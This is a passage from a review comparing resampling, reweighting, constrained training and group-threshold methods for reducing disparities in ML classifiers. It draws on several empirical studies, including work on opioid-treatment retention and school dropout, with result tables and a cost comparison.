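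Lamba and colleagues tried six fixed recipes for resampling, applying each one both by copying rows and by deleting them. The two methods gave similar results. Several recipes helped in the school dropout and classroom project problems, but none produced a fair result in the jail inmate or housing problems. Group thresholds removed most or all of the disparity in all four problems, with a negligible loss of precision. Lamba and colleagues suggest that the loss was small because far more people needed help than could get it, so there were many equally good ways to choose whom to help.

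These results are evidence against fixed resampling recipes more than against resampling itself. One recipe made the two groups equal in size but kept the share of positives within each, which in theory does not change the decisions of a flexible model that has group membership as an input. The others changed the share of positives to a preset value, such as one half, which has no particular connection to the thresholds that would equalise true positive rates. For the threshold method, Lamba and colleagues searched for those thresholds on data from one period and then tested them on the next. They did not try a comparable search over training proportions.

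A method that constrains the training objective helped slightly on three problems and worsened results on the fourth. It applied the constraint at the model's own decision boundary, but the organisation's budget put the actual cut-off elsewhere.

Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, compared all three routes on 366,825 episodes of outpatient treatment for opioid addiction. A false positive was a patient whom the model wrongly expected to drop out. Black patients had much higher false positive rates than white patients, and the table shows the gap in percentage points:

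| Model | No correction | Kamiran–Calders weights | Agarwal and colleagues' game | Group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 29.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Random forest | 25.3 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Gradient boosting | 26.8 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Neural network | 28.3 | 4.3 | not tested | 19.9 |

Kamiran–Calders weights worked surprisingly well for a method that involves no search. About 60% of Black patients and 53% of white patients dropped out, so the weights imply thresholds of 0.56 for Black patients and 0.49 for white patients. Such a small change can remove most of a 27-point gap only if many patients are close to the threshold. That is plausible here because the models predicted poorly, with an area under the ROC curve of at most 0.69.

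Wang and colleagues attribute the failure of thresholds on the neural network to scores close to 0 or 1, which leave little room for adjustment. This can't be the whole explanation, because their threshold method can also randomise, and randomised thresholds can equalise false positive rates for any set of scores. A mismatch between the data used to set the thresholds and the test data, or a fault in the software set-up, seems more likely.

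Narrowing the gap between groups' false positive rates did not always reduce mistakes. Changing the decision thresholds lowered the rate for Black patients but raised it for white patients, and in some experiments both groups' rates rose while the gap shrank.

### Searching for the best weights

Kamiran–Calders weights give one point near the trade-off curve, and a search can find others. In *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) searched with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and randomly alters the best candidates so far. Each candidate was a set of weights between 0 and 2, one for each group-label cell. The researchers compared the evolved weights with equal weights and Kamiran–Calders weights for random forests on 11 datasets.

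Their measure of success was the area of the accuracy–fairness plane covered by a method's best models, so a method scores well by offering many good trade-offs. With accuracy and demographic parity as the goals, evolved weights beat both Kamiran–Calders weights and equal weights on 10 of the 11 datasets. When the fairness goal was instead to keep each subgroup's false negative rate close to the overall rate, they beat both on only 2. Across all the datasets, Kamiran–Calders weights were not significantly better than equal weights.

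The design of the comparison favours the evolved weights. Each method got 1,000 tries per run, but for the other two methods only the random seed changed, so they kept producing almost the same trade-off. Saini and colleagues also chose each method's best models by their results on the test data, which rewards variety and luck, especially on small datasets (one had only 303 people). They did not test group thresholds or a simple search over t, which would also have produced a range of trade-offs. The study shows that searching over cell weights is better than fixing them in advance, but not that the search needs a genetic algorithm.

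Saini and colleagues also point out that a search can satisfy demographic parity without making anyone better off. In their example, a model accepts three of the four people in one group and neither of the two in the other. With new weights, it accepts only one person in the first group and still nobody in the second. The gap in acceptance rates falls from 0.75 to 0.25, and accuracy stays at 67%.

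### Estimating the best possible trade-off

Sharma and colleagues estimate a trade-off curve from class probabilities and group membership. Comparing methods with this curve can show whether all of them are far from the optimum, which comparing them only with each other can't. To estimate the curve, Sharma and colleagues use one part of the data to estimate the group thresholds for each t, and the other part to estimate the error rate and disparity that those thresholds produce.

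They tested it on simulated data with known probabilities, on photographs, using the share of human labellers who chose a label as its probability, and on Adult. Their curve varied least over five runs. Three fairness algorithms were above it, including the game of Agarwal and colleagues. Some of the algorithms were well above the lowest possible error even with no fairness constraint, so part of their shortfall comes from the underlying model, which is the problem unprocessing addresses.

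A fourth method, MIFPO, often gave a curve below theirs for demographic parity. Sharma and colleagues explain that MIFPO computes a different lower bound, which may not be achievable.

The estimate of the lowest possible error rate is only as accurate as the probabilities used to compute it. Overconfident probabilities make the estimate too low. For example, accepting someone whose true probability is 0.8 but whose predicted probability is 0.9 counts as 0.1 expected errors instead of 0.2. Probabilities that ignore useful features make the estimate too high. If the lender in the two-group example knew only each group's average repayment rate, it would estimate the lowest possible error rate at 42%, when it is really 24%. For Adult, the probabilities came from a logistic regression, so a better model could in principle have a lower error rate than the estimated minimum.

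The mathematical guarantee is also loose. To ensure that the estimated error rate is within one percentage point of the truth with 95% probability, the second part of the data alone would need about 860,000 people, while the whole Adult dataset has about 49,000.

### Retraining, data and later changes

Even where the three routes make similar decisions, their costs differ:

| Method | Models to train | Changing the permitted gap later |
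|---|---|---|
| Resampling with a search for t | One for each t, about ten in all | Search again |
| Group costs | One for each t, or up to two per round of the game | Search again |
| Kamiran–Calders weights | One | Not possible with these weights |
| Group thresholds | One | Recompute the thresholds |

In Cruz and Hardt's experiments, solving for the thresholds usually took a few seconds once the scores were available. The two algorithms of Agarwal and colleagues took 10 to 100 times as long to train as the ordinary model. But FairGBM, a version of gradient boosting with built-in fairness constraints, added relatively little time, so in-processing is slow mainly when it trains many models. Saini and colleagues' search required the most computation, since it tested 1,000 sets of weights with ten-fold cross-validation, which means training about 10,000 random forests per run.

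Zeng and colleagues adjusted t during training, so each requested gap needed only one training run of the neural network per split. With five gaps and 50 random splits, resampling and group costs each need 250 runs. Group thresholds need only 50, because the same network can be used for all five gaps in a split.

Thresholds are also easier to update when the population changes. Lamba and colleagues carried forward the number of people to select from each group rather than the thresholds, because scores drift over time and a fixed threshold could select too many or too few people. A lender that resamples must keep its old records, including each borrower's group, to retrain with new weights. It cannot compute those weights if it has deleted the group records to comply with data protection law.

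The main drawback of thresholds is that they require knowing every new applicant's group. All three of Zeng and colleagues' methods had the same drawback in their experiments, because each used a separate rule for each group. None of these comparisons tested how close a blind model with cell weights comes to the best blind rule.
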